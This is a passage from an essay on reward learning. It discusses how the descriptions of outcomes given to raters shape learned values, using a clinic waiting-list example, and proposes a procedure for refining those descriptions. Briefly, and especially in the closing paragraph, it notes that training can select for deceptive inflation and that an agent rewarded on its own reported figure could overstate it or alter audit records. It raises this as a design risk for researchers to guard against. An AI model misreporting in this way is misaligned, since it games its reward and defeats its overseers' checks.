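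A catch-all can show that a description needs closer checking, but not which clause to add. Past surprises may also be a poor guide to what an agent that optimises hard will do, because clinics run by people usually produce unforeseen outcomes by accident, whereas training can select for deceptive inflation. Audits of similar agents would be better evidence.

Someone who thinks of a new possibility may not need to find out whether it is true. Quiggin (2013), in *The value of information and the value of awareness*, compares the benefit of becoming aware of a possibility with the benefit of learning whether it is true. Suppose hard and mild winters are equally likely, and a clinic gets 2 if it has prepared only for the winter that comes and 0 if it has prepared only for the other. A manager who thinks only of hard winters prepares only for those and gets 1 on average. A mixed plan would give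 1.6 in either winter, so becoming aware of mild winters is worth 0.6, and a perfect forecast is worth a further 0.4. The two benefits add up to 1 whatever the mixed plan gives, so awareness is worth most when one plan works well for both possibilities. A manager who doesn't distinguish the winters at all, and considers only plans that do equally well in both, will choose the mixed plan anyway, so awareness is worth nothing.

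In *The value of information under unawareness*, Galanis shows that more information can have negative value for someone with limited awareness, even if they have accurate beliefs about everything they are aware of. This can happen because the possibilities that come to mind are themselves a clue to what is happening, which the person can misread.

### Choosing the distinctions expresses values

The choice of how to describe outcomes to raters affects which preferences the agent can learn. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz (2024) argues that how people divide up their options is part of what they value. In one of her examples, Hamza always picks the option that is best for birds. When he buys windows, he sorts them into single-glazed and double-glazed and chooses the type that is slightly safer for birds on average. He knows that glass with a visible coating is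 much safer for them than glass with a transparent one, but he doesn't use that distinction when he plans. On Aronowitz's view, Hamza is ambivalent about birds if he consistently ignores distinctions that matter to them.

Others would say that Hamza cares fully about birds and has merely sorted the windows badly. Aronowitz accepts a similar view of some artificial agents. A designer who first decides what a maze-running robot should achieve can then work out which features of the maze the robot needs to represent. The value of a representation is the value of the plan it leads to, minus a penalty for the resources needed to use it. The representation then only reflects the values the designer began with.

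In reward learning, engineers first choose the descriptions, then derive the reward from comparisons between them. If a form describes a waiting list only as "cleared", "halved" or "unchanged", raters can reward only changes in its length, however much the engineers care about whether patients are treated. The effect on patients is the same whether we call the form a mistake or an expression of values.

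People also divide events differently without noticing. In a 2018 study that Aronowitz cites, native speakers of French and German watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. French speakers tend to use a new verb when a moving person turns, and they marked a new event at that point more often than the German speakers did. This is a reason to let nurses and patients, as well as the engineers who write the form, suggest distinctions.

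### A procedure and its blind spots

Engineers could combine these ideas as follows:

1. List the ways each description could come true, with help from raters, people affected by the decision and the agent's world model. Add a catch-all for anything missing.
2. Ask raters to value the best and worst cases, and to say how likely the good ones must be before they prefer the description to its alternative. For the clinic, the answer is about 83%.
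3. Compare that threshold with the world model's prediction, allowing for errors in the model. If the agent can choose between the cases, compare the worst one it might bring about with the best case under the alternative.
4. If the ranking fails, add the distinction with the highest expected value after costs, and ask again. Repeat some of the old questions too, to measure noise.
5. Stop when every ranking that could affect the agent's plans is safe, or when further detail costs more than it is worth. Don't let the agent act on rankings that still fail.

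Engineers can also use the repeated questions in step 4 to check the new wording for side effects. By Dietrich's rules, splitting one outcome may change the zero point and unit of the other utilities, but not their relative distances. Suppose the list could also be "down by a quarter". After engineers split "cleared", the gap in utility between "halved" and "down by a quarter" should keep the same ratio to the gap between "down by a quarter" and "unchanged". If the ratio shifts by more than noise would explain, the new wording has affected judgements that it should not have changed.

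Some of the remaining problems correspond to three kinds of uncertainty that Drechsler (2012), in *Rationality, decisions and large worlds*, says small-world models can't represent. The first is ambiguity, where people can't settle on a single probability. Asking for a threshold reduces the need for a precise estimate from the rater, but the world model's estimate still has to be clearly above or below that threshold. The second is uncertainty about what an option would lead to, even in a known situation. Drechsler shows that people who dislike this uncertainty will favour the status quo, so a rater might choose "unchanged" because it is familiar. The third is an incomplete list of possibilities, which the catch-all covers only roughly.

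The procedure also relies on averaging. A rater who dislikes risk might rank each pair of descriptions correctly and still disagree with the agent about a plan that could lead to either one.

Finally, engineers have to identify the variable that represents treatment in the agent's world model. If they can't recognise one, they can't compare the model's predictions with the rater's 83%. If they instead ask the agent for the figure and reward it when its plans pass, they give it a reason to overstate it, for example by reporting 95%. Auditing patients' records would give them an independent figure, provided the agent can't alter the records.
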